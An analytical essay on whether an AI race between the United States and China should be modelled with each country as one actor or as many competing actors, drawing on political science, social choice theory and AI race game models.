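# Whether to model a country in an AI race as one actor or as many

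## What it means to treat a country as one actor

In November 2024 Jacob Helberg, a member of a US congressional commission on relations with China, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks. The commission had just proposed that the United States fund a project modelled on the Manhattan Project to build one (Martina and Tong, 2024). American politicians also talk about their own country as one actor. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two examples from a Senate hearing in May 2025. The Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China".

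Helberg's sentence has a country as its subject, and it is true only if three other things are true. China must have one goal, AGI. Some person or body must decide on China's behalf. And that decision-maker must control the engineers, the companies that employ them and the suppliers of their chips and money. But leaders might want AGI and be unable to make the companies pursue it, or company founders might want it while leaders care more about factory robots. On the day of the commission's report, Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* asked whether China was racing towards AGI at all, and the answer depends partly on who counts as China.

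### The two models

A single-actor model treats a country as having one set of goals and one decision-maker. An analyst using it names the country's goal, lists its possible moves, and predicts that the country will make the move that best serves the goal given what the rival is doing. A several-actor model gives the state, companies, investors and others within a country their own goals and powers. The country's actions then result from their orders, bargains, purchases and evasions, and the outcome may be one that none of them intended.

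Two common nicknames for these models, "monolith" for one actor and "patchwork" for many, come from ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. This early 2025 debate was between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic". ChinaTalk favored the Skeptic, but it also faulted the question itself, which "assumes a monolith where none exists", and described China's AI industry as a patchwork.

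The single-actor model is a limiting case of the several-actor model. The two give the same forecasts if everyone in the country shares a goal, or if one body can overrule all the others instantly and without sacrificing anything. Analysts who disagree about which model to use are disagreeing about how close a real country comes to meeting either condition, which may vary from one decision to the next.

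### A real will, or only the appearance of one

People who write "China wants" may mean either of two things. The literal claim is that the country has a will of its own, in addition to the wills of its people. The weaker "as if" claim is that the country usually does what a lone decision-maker with a single ranking of outcomes would do, even if nobody in the country holds that ranking.

Most defenders of the single-actor model claim only that states behave as if they were single actors. Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, observed that scholars of nearly every school attribute interests, beliefs and rationality to states, but that most of them, when pressed on whether such "state persons" are real, call them a useful fiction that stands for the behaviour of many individuals. Wendt himself argued that states are real purposive actors, though not conscious ones.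 Part of his case is what philosophers of science call a miracle argument: theories built on state persons work so well that it would be a miracle if the concept referred to nothing.

That argument assumes that theories treating states as single actors work well. Whether they do for China or the United States in the case of AI is a disputed empirical question. Even if they do, a concept can be useful without being literally true, as defenders of the "as if" claim would point out. The choice between the two readings still matters, because if the "as if" reading is right, an analyst could in principle replace every statement about what China wants with statements about people in China and lose only brevity, whereas if Wendt is right, the analyst would also lose some of the explanation.

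In the same article, Wendt draws a more practical distinction between internal personhood, which comes from an entity's own structure, and external personhood, which comes from recognition by others. His examples are Taiwan, which governs itself without general recognition as a state, and Somalia, which had recognition without a government in control. China and the United States are both fully recognized, so each can sign an AI agreement as a single party. Whether signing would change what happens in a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco depends on the country's internal structure.

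Pointing out that China contains many people with many aims refutes only the claim that it is literally one actor, because those people can still work in one direction. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025, names state institutions, elite labs and firms separately, then describes them as "mobilized in concert". To answer it, a critic has to show that this coordination is weak or absent. Political scientists have long argued over when such unity is a fair assumption. Graham Allison stressed the pull of rival offices inside a government, while James Fearon modelled states as single rational actors to explain wars between them.

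### Who the several actors are

Eight kinds of actor recur in accounts of AI competition. Their usual aims are below, with Chinese examples mostly from ChinaTalk's debate.

- Central leadership wants growth, political stability and technology that rivals cannot cut off. China's top leaders treat AI as a major priority, but as one among many technologies.
- Ministries and regulators want programmes of their own and rules that others obey. China's industry ministry put AGI into a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, while its internet regulator kept Baidu waiting months for permission to release a chatbot to the public.
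- Local governments want investment, jobs and local champions. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have all announced AGI initiatives, whose fine print dwells on health care, government services and city management.
- Large technology firms want revenue and customers for their existing businesses. Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, has promised 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure.
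- Startup founders often want AGI itself. "Our destination is AGI," in the words of Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek.
- Chipmakers want buyers, and protection from competitors. When Washington relaxed its export controls (government limits on selling goods or technology abroad) on one Nvidia chip, Beijing restricted imports to favour Chinese producers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.
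- Private investors want returns, preferably soon. Liang has complained that Chinese venture capital is after quick money.
- State investors want to support official priorities without large losses. They include state banks and government guidance funds, which direct public and private money into favoured industries. The Bank of China has pledged one trillion yuan over five years, spread from chips to robots to new materials.

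Some of these aims conflict directly. Imported Nvidia chips help a Chinese lab that is short of computing power but hurt a Chinese chipmaker. Other aims are different but compatible. A founder who wants to build AGI and a mayor who wants a data centre can sign the same contract.

The list fits the United States too, though state investors matter much less there and large firms matter more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. American AI leaders also disagree about how soon AGI is achievable, but ChinaTalk judged that the private sector's money and computing power give talk of a race more substance in the United States than in China.

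### What a race requires

A race needs at least two parties that seek the same prize and respond to each other. A party that seeks the prize alone is not in a race, however fast it moves, and neither are two parties that both seek it but would not change pace on news of each other.

People who doubt that the US and China are racing to AGI can rely on a single-actor model as heavily as those who believe it. Their most common objection is that China isn't racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who makes this point and adds that the AGI race that does exist is mostly between American companies. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) makes the same argument in its title, which compares a country with companies. That comparison leaves out DeepSeek's founder, who heads a Chinese company and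 has declared AGI as an aim. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also treats China as one actor when it concludes that the country "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) had reached a similar view a year earlier, holding that the rhetoric had shifted towards a race but that no race to AGI was yet under way.

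According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, the US government's AI action plan of July 2025 treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that a race is for something that only one side can enjoy and that neither side can exclude the other from. AI models are the reverse, since OpenAI has shut out Chinese users, and one person's use of an open DeepSeek model leaves just as much for everyone else.

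This is right about the use of models, but it leaves out what the racers say they want. They fear that the first country to build AGI could gain dominance over the rest, and two countries cannot both have that. Whether such a prize exists is uncertain. Lawfare published an argument that an AI arms race has no finish line short of a pre-emptive war of conquest. More than one country can win other prizes, such as diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use across an economy. So whether "the AI race" is a race or ordinary commerce may depend on how the prize is described. CEPA, a think tank, prefers to describe it as commerce, with dozens of private actors competing for revenue and market share.

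How many actors a model needs also depends on what the race is for. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports a view from San Francisco and Washington that if AI systems soon take over AI research and each generation builds a better one, whoever starts that process first wins. On this view, China's robots, open models and factory software hardly matter. That is a serious reason to leave most of a country's separate efforts out of the model, but a weaker reason to model the country as one actor instead, because the party that starts the process would initially be a company.

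The remaining requirement is response, and because of it, a belief in a race can create one. If Washington speeds up because it thinks Beijing is racing, and Beijing speeds up in response, the belief becomes true. Rendall and colleagues therefore urge the United States to avoid provoking a race that they do not think China has yet joined.

### Where the two countries stand

American companies lead at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time. On an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. Gaps in scores vary more than these time lags because they depend on the test. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows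 after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites an estimated gap of 3% on one benchmark after a DeepSeek release in September. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives scores from a different index in November, with the best public American model at 65 points and the best Chinese one at 47. According to The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen*, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence expect the gap to widen in 2027 because new American rules in November tightened Chinese access to advanced Nvidia chips, including those rented abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

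### Three tests for a better model

Every model leaves things out, so simplicity alone is not a reason to reject the single-actor model. One model is better than another if it works better for a given purpose, and three purposes matter here.

Most obviously, a model should yield predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. Analysts can avoid that test with either model. Chan, in testimony to a House committee in April 2026, described Chinese policymakers and industry as running several AI races at once, with more interest in efficient models than in AGI. An analyst attached to the single-actor model can accommodate that by saying China is racing towards a different goal. An analyst who uses eight actors without fixed weights can explain any event just as easily, because it will fit some actor's interests. Both analysts can prevent this by stating beforehand what would count against their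 view. ChinaTalk did so in its debate, saying it would count against its conclusion if the government or major investors radically centralised resources while changing their tone in public.

A model meant to help someone decide also needs extra detail only where it would change the decision. A company guarding its AI models against theft may need the same security whether the thief works for a ministry or a rival firm. The distinction may matter more when deciding whether to slow AI development. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, arguing that if democracies slow by more than their lead, "CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". The phrase treats Chinese labs and the Chinese Communist Party as one rival, and it suggests that this rival will keep its pace whatever the democracies do.

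ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, starts from the labs instead. American labs have roughly 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Outsiders measure a lead of about half that. The think tank IFP estimates that distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, accounts for the missing six and a half months. If American labs held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would be learning from models roughly six months older, and the American lead might barely change. ChinaTalk concedes that there is little evidence for the distillation figure, so it could be well off. But the decision whether to slow down depends on how much Chinese labs rely on distillation, and nobody would discover that reliance by asking how badly China wants to win. A single-actor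 model could include it once someone had found it by studying the labs.

Finally, an analyst has to be able to observe the model's inputs. A single-actor model needs few, but the main one, the country's goal, is hard to observe. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that policy discussions in Beijing are opaque, so scholars have to infer intent from public messages and successive revisions of rules. A several-actor model needs many more facts, but a good number of them are recorded in budgets, company accounts, chip orders and licences. The analyst cannot easily find out, however, which actors prevail when they disagree.

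Qian describes three errors that distort the inputs to either model: mistaking ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole landscape. Analysts can make the first error by reading a central policy document, such as China's 2017 AI plan, as a report of what the country can do. The third error is more likely in a several-actor model. Founders give interviews, unlike the Politburo, and analysts may treat one talkative founder as representative of an industry.

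## When many actors' goals add up to one national goal

Textbook economic models of competition treat a firm as a single actor that pursues profit, although its managers, engineers and shareholders may disagree. Kenneth Waltz borrowed this assumption for world politics in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which compared states to firms and the international system to a market. *Towards an Alternative Image of the State* (2019) quotes his admission that states "are in fact not unitary purposive actors". But Waltz expected competition to make states behave in similar ways whatever went on inside them, because a state that neglects its security risks decline or conquest, just as a firm that ignores profit tends to go bankrupt.

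Competition constrains states less than it does firms, though. Waltz observed that few states cease to exist, and neither China nor the United States will disappear because it backed the wrong AI policy for five years. He also wanted to explain broad patterns in world politics, not the decisions of a particular government. Morrow (1988), in *Social Choice and System Structure in World Politics*, points out that Waltz accepted the need to know a state's preferences before explaining its specific actions, and a decision by China's government to fund AGI research would be one such action. Business scholars have also grown less sure that a firm can be treated as one actor. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, trace these doubts to 1963, when Richard Cyert and James March described firms as coalitions whose internal groups bargain over goals.

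### Contradictory acts and inconsistent choices

The best-known alternative in the study of foreign policy predates Waltz's book. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) used three models to explain why the United States blockaded Cuba in October 1962 after discovering Soviet nuclear missiles there. Model I, Allison's version of the single-actor model, treats the blockade as the choice that best served American goals. Model II treats it as the output of large organisations following their routines. Model III treats it as the outcome of bargaining among officials of unequal power, an outcome that may not match what any of them planned.

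Allison compared the analyst to someone watching chess on a screen that shows only the moves. The viewer would naturally assume that each side has one player. But after several games, the viewer might see a black rook help lose a black knight when black gains nothing except that the rook now guards that side of the board. That would suggest that several players share the black pieces.

In the 1960s the Soviet Union was spending heavily on missile defence while its relations with Washington were improving. The US president called this a paradox. Allison replied that it is a paradox only if one assumes that a single, consistent actor made both choices.

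A country modelled as a single actor can still have several goals. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, observe that nothing in rational choice theory limits an actor to one goal. A single actor could want both missile defences and better relations. Likewise, if China's industry ministry funds AGI, the metaverse and humanoid robots in the same round, that doesn't show that China is divided. A rational actor's preferences must be consistent, though, so if it chooses A over B and B over C, it must choose A over C.

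This test fits the "as if" reading of the single-actor model, because it doesn't matter how the choices come about. Christopher Achen and Snidal took this position in a debate over nuclear deterrence, in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (1989). They disagreed about whether leaders really calculate expected benefits, but agreed that deterrence theory holds either way if behaviour follows the axioms of rational choice.

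### When division makes policy worse

In a 1998 review of theories of foreign policy, James Fearon distinguished two senses in which domestic politics can matter. In the narrower sense, it matters when it leads a state to adopt a worse policy than a unified, rational state would have chosen. In the broader sense, it matters whenever something about a state besides its relative power, such as its type of government, helps explain what it does.

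Much of the argument that China is not racing to AGI concerns only the broader sense, because an analyst can account for it by changing China's goal in the model while still treating China as one actor. In the narrower sense, internal division matters only if it leaves the country with a worse policy than a unified state would choose.

A country's AI labs can compete with each other and still serve one national goal. Bendor and Hammond describe how the US Navy office developing the Polaris missile had several teams work independently on one key component, to raise the odds that at least one would finish on time. If each of *n* teams succeeds with probability *p*, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Five AI labs with a 30% chance each would have an 83% chance between them, provided that their chances are independent. Labs that all lack the same chips would tend to fail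 together, so the real figure would be lower. A unified government might therefore have chosen to fund all five labs, even though their rivalry makes them look uncoordinated.

The clearest harm comes when everyone would prefer a different result but nobody can reach it alone. For example, local governments that each build a half-empty data centre might all gain by agreeing to build fewer. In other cases, Fearon's test is harder to apply because it requires knowing what a unified state would have chosen, and a divided country may have no consistent ranking of options from which to infer that.

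### A worked preference cycle

In this invented example, three groups with equal power must decide whether their country will put technological self-reliance, diffusion or frontier capability first.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners | Self-reliance | Diffusion | Frontier capability |
| Founders | Frontier capability | Self-reliance | Diffusion |
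| Investors | Diffusion | Frontier capability | Self-reliance |

Planners and founders both prefer self-reliance to diffusion. Planners and investors both prefer diffusion to frontier capability. A single actor with consistent preferences who held both of these views would also prefer self-reliance to frontier capability, but founders and investors both prefer frontier capability to self-reliance. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, forming a preference cycle even though each group's own preferences are consistent.

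The result depends on the order of the votes. If the first vote is between self-reliance and diffusion, self-reliance wins and then loses to frontier capability. If the first vote is between diffusion and frontier capability, diffusion wins and then loses to self-reliance. Whoever sets the agenda can get any of the three outcomes by saving it for the last vote.

That assumes honest voting. Planners who see that frontier capability, their last choice, will otherwise win might vote for diffusion in the first round. Diffusion would then beat self-reliance and then frontier capability, giving the planners their second choice. The agenda still matters, but an observer can no longer infer the planners' first choice from their vote. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that under any deterministic method of choosing among three or more possible outcomes, either one person has full control or people can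 sometimes gain by misrepresenting their preferences in this way. Morrow notes that the proof covers collective decisions in general as well as elections.

Governments rarely decide national strategy through a series of votes, but Bendor and Hammond argue that an organisation chart can work like a voting agenda, because it determines who compares which options before they reach the top. They cite Warner Schilling's study of the US defence budget for 1950. Some planners had proposed replacing the division between land, sea and air forces with separate commands for limited war, all-out war and continental defence. The Navy and the Air Force had been fighting over whether to launch nuclear strikes from sea or land, and the proposal would have moved that dispute inside the all-out war command. In a country with a preference cycle, putting chips and AI models under the same ministry might similarly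 change the national priority even if nobody's preferences changed.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings, and a cleverer rule might seem able to prevent cycles. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can guarantee this without giving up something else. For a group of two or more actors facing three or more options, Arrow wanted a rule that met these conditions:

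- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete and consistent ranking for the group.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how its members rank those two, whatever they think of C.
- No member's preferences automatically become the group's.

No rule meets all five. Majority voting fails on consistency, as in the example above, while a dictatorship fails only the last condition.

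The theorem shows that a consistent national goal isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that any real country's preferences form a cycle. If three actors each ranked three options at random, a cycle would result in one case out of 18. The share rises with more actors and more options, but real preferences aren't random and may be much more orderly. Still, an analyst who writes "China wants X" needs some reason to think that Chinese actors' preferences combine into one goal. The reason may lie in the preferences themselves or in how the country makes decisions. Morrow reached a similar conclusion about relations between states, where preferences and structure jointly determine outcomes.

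### What can restore a single goal

The simplest solution is for one actor to have more than half the weight. That actor wins every comparison, so its ranking becomes the country's ranking. Accounts of China that treat the Communist Party leadership as all-powerful rely on this condition.

How far a leader's preferences determine national policy is an empirical matter, even when the office has great formal authority. In Allison's Model III, the American president bargains with his own officials. Bendor and Hammond asked why he would, when he appoints them and can dismiss them. On their reading of the missile crisis, Kennedy made the decision himself and chose the blockade, which he and his closest associates favoured. But they accept that officials with allies in Congress can hurt a president politically for overruling them, and that officials who know more than he does can influence which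 information and options he sees. They cite a 1975 study by Wilfrid Kohl, which found that bureaucratic politics occurred mostly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference about it. If Kohl's finding also applies in Beijing, where AI is one priority among many, leaders there may dominate a few AI decisions and leave many others to be settled by bargaining among lower-level officials.

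Majority voting also avoids cycles if the options lie on a single line and each actor prefers those nearer its favourite. Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that the middle actor's favourite then beats every alternative. Limits on imports of foreign chips might fit this pattern, since they can range from a ban to free trade. The choice between self-reliance, diffusion and frontier capability doesn't fit it under the rankings above, because each option is some actor's last choice, and nobody would rank the middle of three options on a line last.

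This problem would disappear if investors preferred self-reliance to frontier capability. Nobody would then rank self-reliance last, and it would beat each of the other options by two to one. The country would rank all three options exactly as its planners do, although planners hold only a third of the power. The guarantee of a consistent national ranking generally fails again when a decision has two or more dimensions, such as how much to spend on AI and how to divide the money between state labs and private firms.

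Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, as Morrow notes, and leaves out how strongly anyone cares. Strength of preference matters once actors can compensate each other. Suppose, again for illustration, that the three options have these values to each group, in billions of dollars:

| Group | Self-reliance | Diffusion | Frontier capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Founders | 3 | 0 | 9 |
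| Investors | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 13 |

The rankings are the same as before, but frontier capability now has the highest total. If the country starts with either of the other options, some set of payments would leave every group better off after a switch to frontier capability. The groups may still disagree about who pays how much, but they have no reason to settle on a different option.

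For many actors' goals to add up to one national goal, the actors need payments that they all value and promises that they can rely on. A ministry can subsidise a lab for using weaker domestic chips, but a lab would find it harder to compensate a security agency for a risk that the agency considers intolerable. Compensation also matters in two-level games, in which a government bargaining abroad must satisfy the actors at home who can block a deal.

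Even without payments, a divided country can have one consistent goal. Achen argued this in a 1988 conference paper whose title states its conclusion: "A State with Bureaucratic Politics Is Representable as a Unitary Rational Actor". The conclusion certainly holds if each actor's preferences are consistent, their strengths are comparable, each actor has a fixed weight, and the country always chooses the option with the highest weighted total:

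U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is the value of option x to actor i, and wᵢ is that actor's weight. Every option gets one score, so the ranking of options cannot contain a cycle. Forecasting models that weight each actor's position by its power are based on a related idea.

However, the weights have to stay fixed. With equal weights, the figures in the table favour frontier capability over self-reliance by 13 to 9. If the planners' weight doubles, self-reliance rises to 15, while frontier capability stays at 13 because planners gain nothing from it. An outside observer would conclude that the country's goal had changed, even though no actor's goals had. Weights may also differ by subject. If planners have more weight on chips and founders have more on model releases, the country could be consistent on each subject but inconsistent across the two.

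Some of these conditions still matter even when all the actors share a goal. Bendor and Hammond point out that people who want the same thing can still disagree about how to get it, or fail to coordinate because each sees different evidence. A founder who expects AGI in three years and an official who expects it in thirty might both care most about national strength and still want very different budgets. They have more reason to persuade each other than to bargain, and new evidence could end the dispute. So a country divided by beliefs might unite much faster after a startling AI result than a country divided by interests.

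### When overruling has a price

In a hierarchy, subordinates often act first and superiors decide whether to intervene. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, shows that this can produce inconsistent choices even with only two people. In Jo's model, a subordinate sets a policy and a boss can change it, but changing it takes time and effort. Jo had American government agencies in mind, but the model also suits a ministry dealing with an AI lab.

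Suppose that the ministry wants the lab to use only domestic chips and the lab wants only imported ones. The ministry gains one point for every ten percentage points of domestic chips, and overruling the lab costs it seven points. These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern is Jo's:

- Given a choice between all imports and an even mix, the lab picks imports. The ministry could gain only five points by intervening, so it doesn't.
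- Given a choice between an even mix and all domestic chips, the lab picks the mix. The ministry could again gain only five points, and again lets it pass.
- Given a choice between all imports and all domestic chips, the lab picks imports. The ministry now gains ten points by overruling it, which is worth the cost.

Together, they choose imports over a mix, a mix over domestic chips, and domestic chips over imports, which is a cycle. The cycle occurs even though the options lie on a single line and the ministry has the last word, because using that power has serious drawbacks.

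Their behaviour is still predictable. When the subordinate can choose any policy, Jo's model has a single solution, in which the subordinate moves as close to its own favourite as the boss will tolerate. In this example, the lab uses 30% domestic chips, the smallest share the ministry would accept rather than overrule the lab. If the ministry lost two points by overruling, the lab would have to use 80%. If it lost none, the share would be 100%, and a single-actor model with the ministry's goal would be exact.

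An outsider who saw the 30% figure might conclude that the country wants mostly imported chips with some domestic ones, though neither party wants that mix. The mistake could go unnoticed as long as the lab could use both kinds. But suppose a software change forces the lab to choose one. A single actor whose ideal was 30%, and who disliked going over or under it equally, would switch to all imports, since 30 is closer to zero than to 100. The actual country would switch to all domestic chips, because the ministry would now find it worthwhile to intervene.

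Jo also works out whose views affect policy. If the boss will tolerate the subordinate's preferred policy, the subordinate gets exactly that, and small changes in the boss's views don't affect it. Otherwise, the policy changes with the boss's views, and small changes in the subordinate's views don't affect it. When overruling a subordinate is difficult, policy may therefore stay the same through several changes of leadership.

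Appointments can mislead outsiders for a related reason. Suppose that a national leader wants labs to use 50% domestic chips, the labs want to use none, and a minister would accept up to 30 percentage points less than they want rather than overrule the labs. A minister who agrees with the leader would get only 20%, while one who wants 80% would get 50%. The leader should therefore appoint the minister who wants 80%, and an observer who assumed that the two agreed would overestimate the share the leader wants. In Jo's model, a legislature choosing an agency can have the same reason to pass over its closest ally.

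### Deriving a goal from the decision rule

An analyst who knows how a group decides could work out its apparent goal instead of assuming one. Csaszar and Eklund offer a method for organisations. They use each member's utility function, which scores how much that member values each option, to calculate the member's probability of approving a project. They then combine the members' probabilities using the organisation's decision rule, and find the utility function that would lead a single decision-maker to approve projects with the same probabilities as the organisation.

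In the simplest example, two members each have a 50% chance of approving a project. The organisation's chance of approving it is 25% if both must agree and 75% if either can approve it alone. On a common logistic scale, where zero means indifference, those chances correspond to scores of about −1.1 and +1.1. The approval rule can therefore make an organisation of two indifferent people reluctant or eager.

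Csaszar and Eklund find that a unanimity rule makes an organisation more averse to risk, because each option gets a score close to the lowest any member gives it. If any one member can approve an option, its score is close to the highest, and the organisation is more willing to take risks. A simple average of the members' scores would usually misrepresent the organisation's goal. A goal derived from the members' scores and the decision rule can replace the usual single goal in a model of competition, and Csaszar and Eklund show that a firm's internal rule can change how the competition turns out.

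The same arithmetic applies to releasing a dangerous AI model. If five labs can each release one without permission, and each has an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one release is 67%. If each lab needs a regulator's consent, and the regulator independently approves half of all requests, the chance falls to 41%. An observer who saw only the releases might call the country without the regulator more reckless, even though the labs in both countries were equally keen to release.

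This method only partly carries over to countries. Approving projects one at a time gives each project its own score, so the preference cycle above cannot arise. But countries also have to choose between competing uses of the same chips and money, and a single set of scores may not exist for those choices. Where one does exist, the analyst still needs to know the members' preferences and must derive the scores again whenever a government adds or removes a veto.

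## Race games played by countries, companies or both

Most mathematical models of AI races treat each player as a single actor. Whether the players are countries or companies affects how many there are, what each stands to lose, and which of them can stop racing.

### Teams of any kind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model in which "teams" race to build the first powerful AI. It does not specify what kind of actor a team is, and its advice about building trust covers both nations and smaller groups.

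Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with a probability equal to that team's safety level; otherwise it causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

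In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than losing, where *s* is the safety level that all the teams use. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which has probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

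With μ and *e* both at 1, an analyst who counts two countries as the teams gets a 50% risk, and one who counts five labs gets 80%. The formula uses only the product of the number of teams and their enmity, so five labs with an enmity of 0.4 face the same 50% risk as two countries with an enmity of 1. Replacing countries with companies therefore needn't raise the estimated risk if companies mind each other's success less than governments do. But the model gives every team the same enmity towards every other, so it can't represent an American lab that would much rather lose to another American lab than to a Chinese one.

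Adding teams can make the race safer. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. This effect outweighs the added competition only if capability matters much more than precautions. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the equations of Armstrong and colleagues give a 3% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five.

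### Two states deciding whether to pause

In a more recent model, the players are explicitly two states. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually all economically relevant fields, could serve a state's own interest. Critics of a moratorium usually answer that it couldn't, because a state that paused alone would fall behind. The model has four main inputs:

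- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard in computing power, research progress and economic size.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, losing the race safely is worth nothing. At 0, it is worth as much as winning.
- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, and C can be far larger than that.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, covers doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead helps.

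Each state either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, of more than 2,700 people, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of control.

When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a paused rival is equivalent to adding 0.15 to a state's lead. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, two equal states each have a 50% chance of winning if both pause, but a state that races alone has an 82% chance. If the rival pauses, pausing is therefore worth 0.5 to a state and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), so racing is better only if C is below about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing cuts a state's chance of winning to 18% and leaves it exposed to the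 rival's mistakes, so pausing is better only if C is above about 8.9.

These thresholds produce four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. The examples below put numbers into their formulas, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| World | What the states do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, C = 1 |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race | Equal states, C = 5 |
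| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal states, C = 10 |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning, C = 3 |

A smaller prize makes pausing easier. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the lower threshold for equal states from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ has almost the same effect on that threshold and also lowers the upper one from 8.9 to 2.2. The equations assume that somebody wins even when both states pause, so a pause in this model is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. A moratorium that kept superintelligence from being built would have different payoffs.

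Roussel and colleagues justify having only two players by pointing to the concentration of computing power and talent. That is a reason to leave out most countries, but not to treat everyone in the United States as one player. In their limitations section, under the heading "Nested games", they acknowledge that they treat nations as rational actors, although real policy comes from the actions of many agents within each nation. Their example is the American electoral cycle, in which a ruling party that wants to keep power may make short-term choices that conflict with the country's long-term interest. The passage doesn't mention companies, which train the models.

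The argument that Roussel and colleagues set out to answer does mention companies. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had warned that a unilateral moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. They recount that it pointed to the head of Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. His announcement is evidence about China's goals only if China shares Alibaba's plans.

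Their case that a moratorium is becoming more likely has a similar gap. In the model, C belongs to a state, but their evidence that people now see C as higher comes from signatories of open letters, poll respondents, heads of AI companies and several governments, mostly in the United States and allied countries. One poll found that 61% of Americans think AI threatens humanity. Whether that makes the American government more willing to pause depends on how public opinion affects its decisions, which the model leaves out.

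A model can add detail about a country without adding players. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) traces national power in AI down to data centres and the cabinets of chips inside them, with separate limits for electricity, water, chips and skilled workers. A rival can attack any of these. But the nation still decides which actions to take, so the model can show a country running short of water but not a utility refusing to supply it.

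### Splitting one player

This invented example is far simpler than the model of Roussel and colleagues, but it isolates the effect of splitting a player. Racing brings a gain of 0.3 and adds a 15% chance of a catastrophe that does harm C. A state that gets the whole gain and suffers all the harm expects a net gain of 0.3 − 0.15C from racing, so it pauses when C exceeds 2. A company gets the same gain but suffers only a tenth of the harm, because the rest would fall on people outside it. It expects 0.3 − 0.015C, so it pauses only when C exceeds 20.

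If C is 10, the state wants to pause and the company wants to race, so the country's behaviour depends on whether the state can overrule the company. If it can do so instantly and at no loss to itself, the country pauses whenever C exceeds 2, and a single-actor model with the state's goal is exact. If the state can't overrule the company at all, the country races until C reaches 20, and a single-actor model is exact only if it uses the company's goal.

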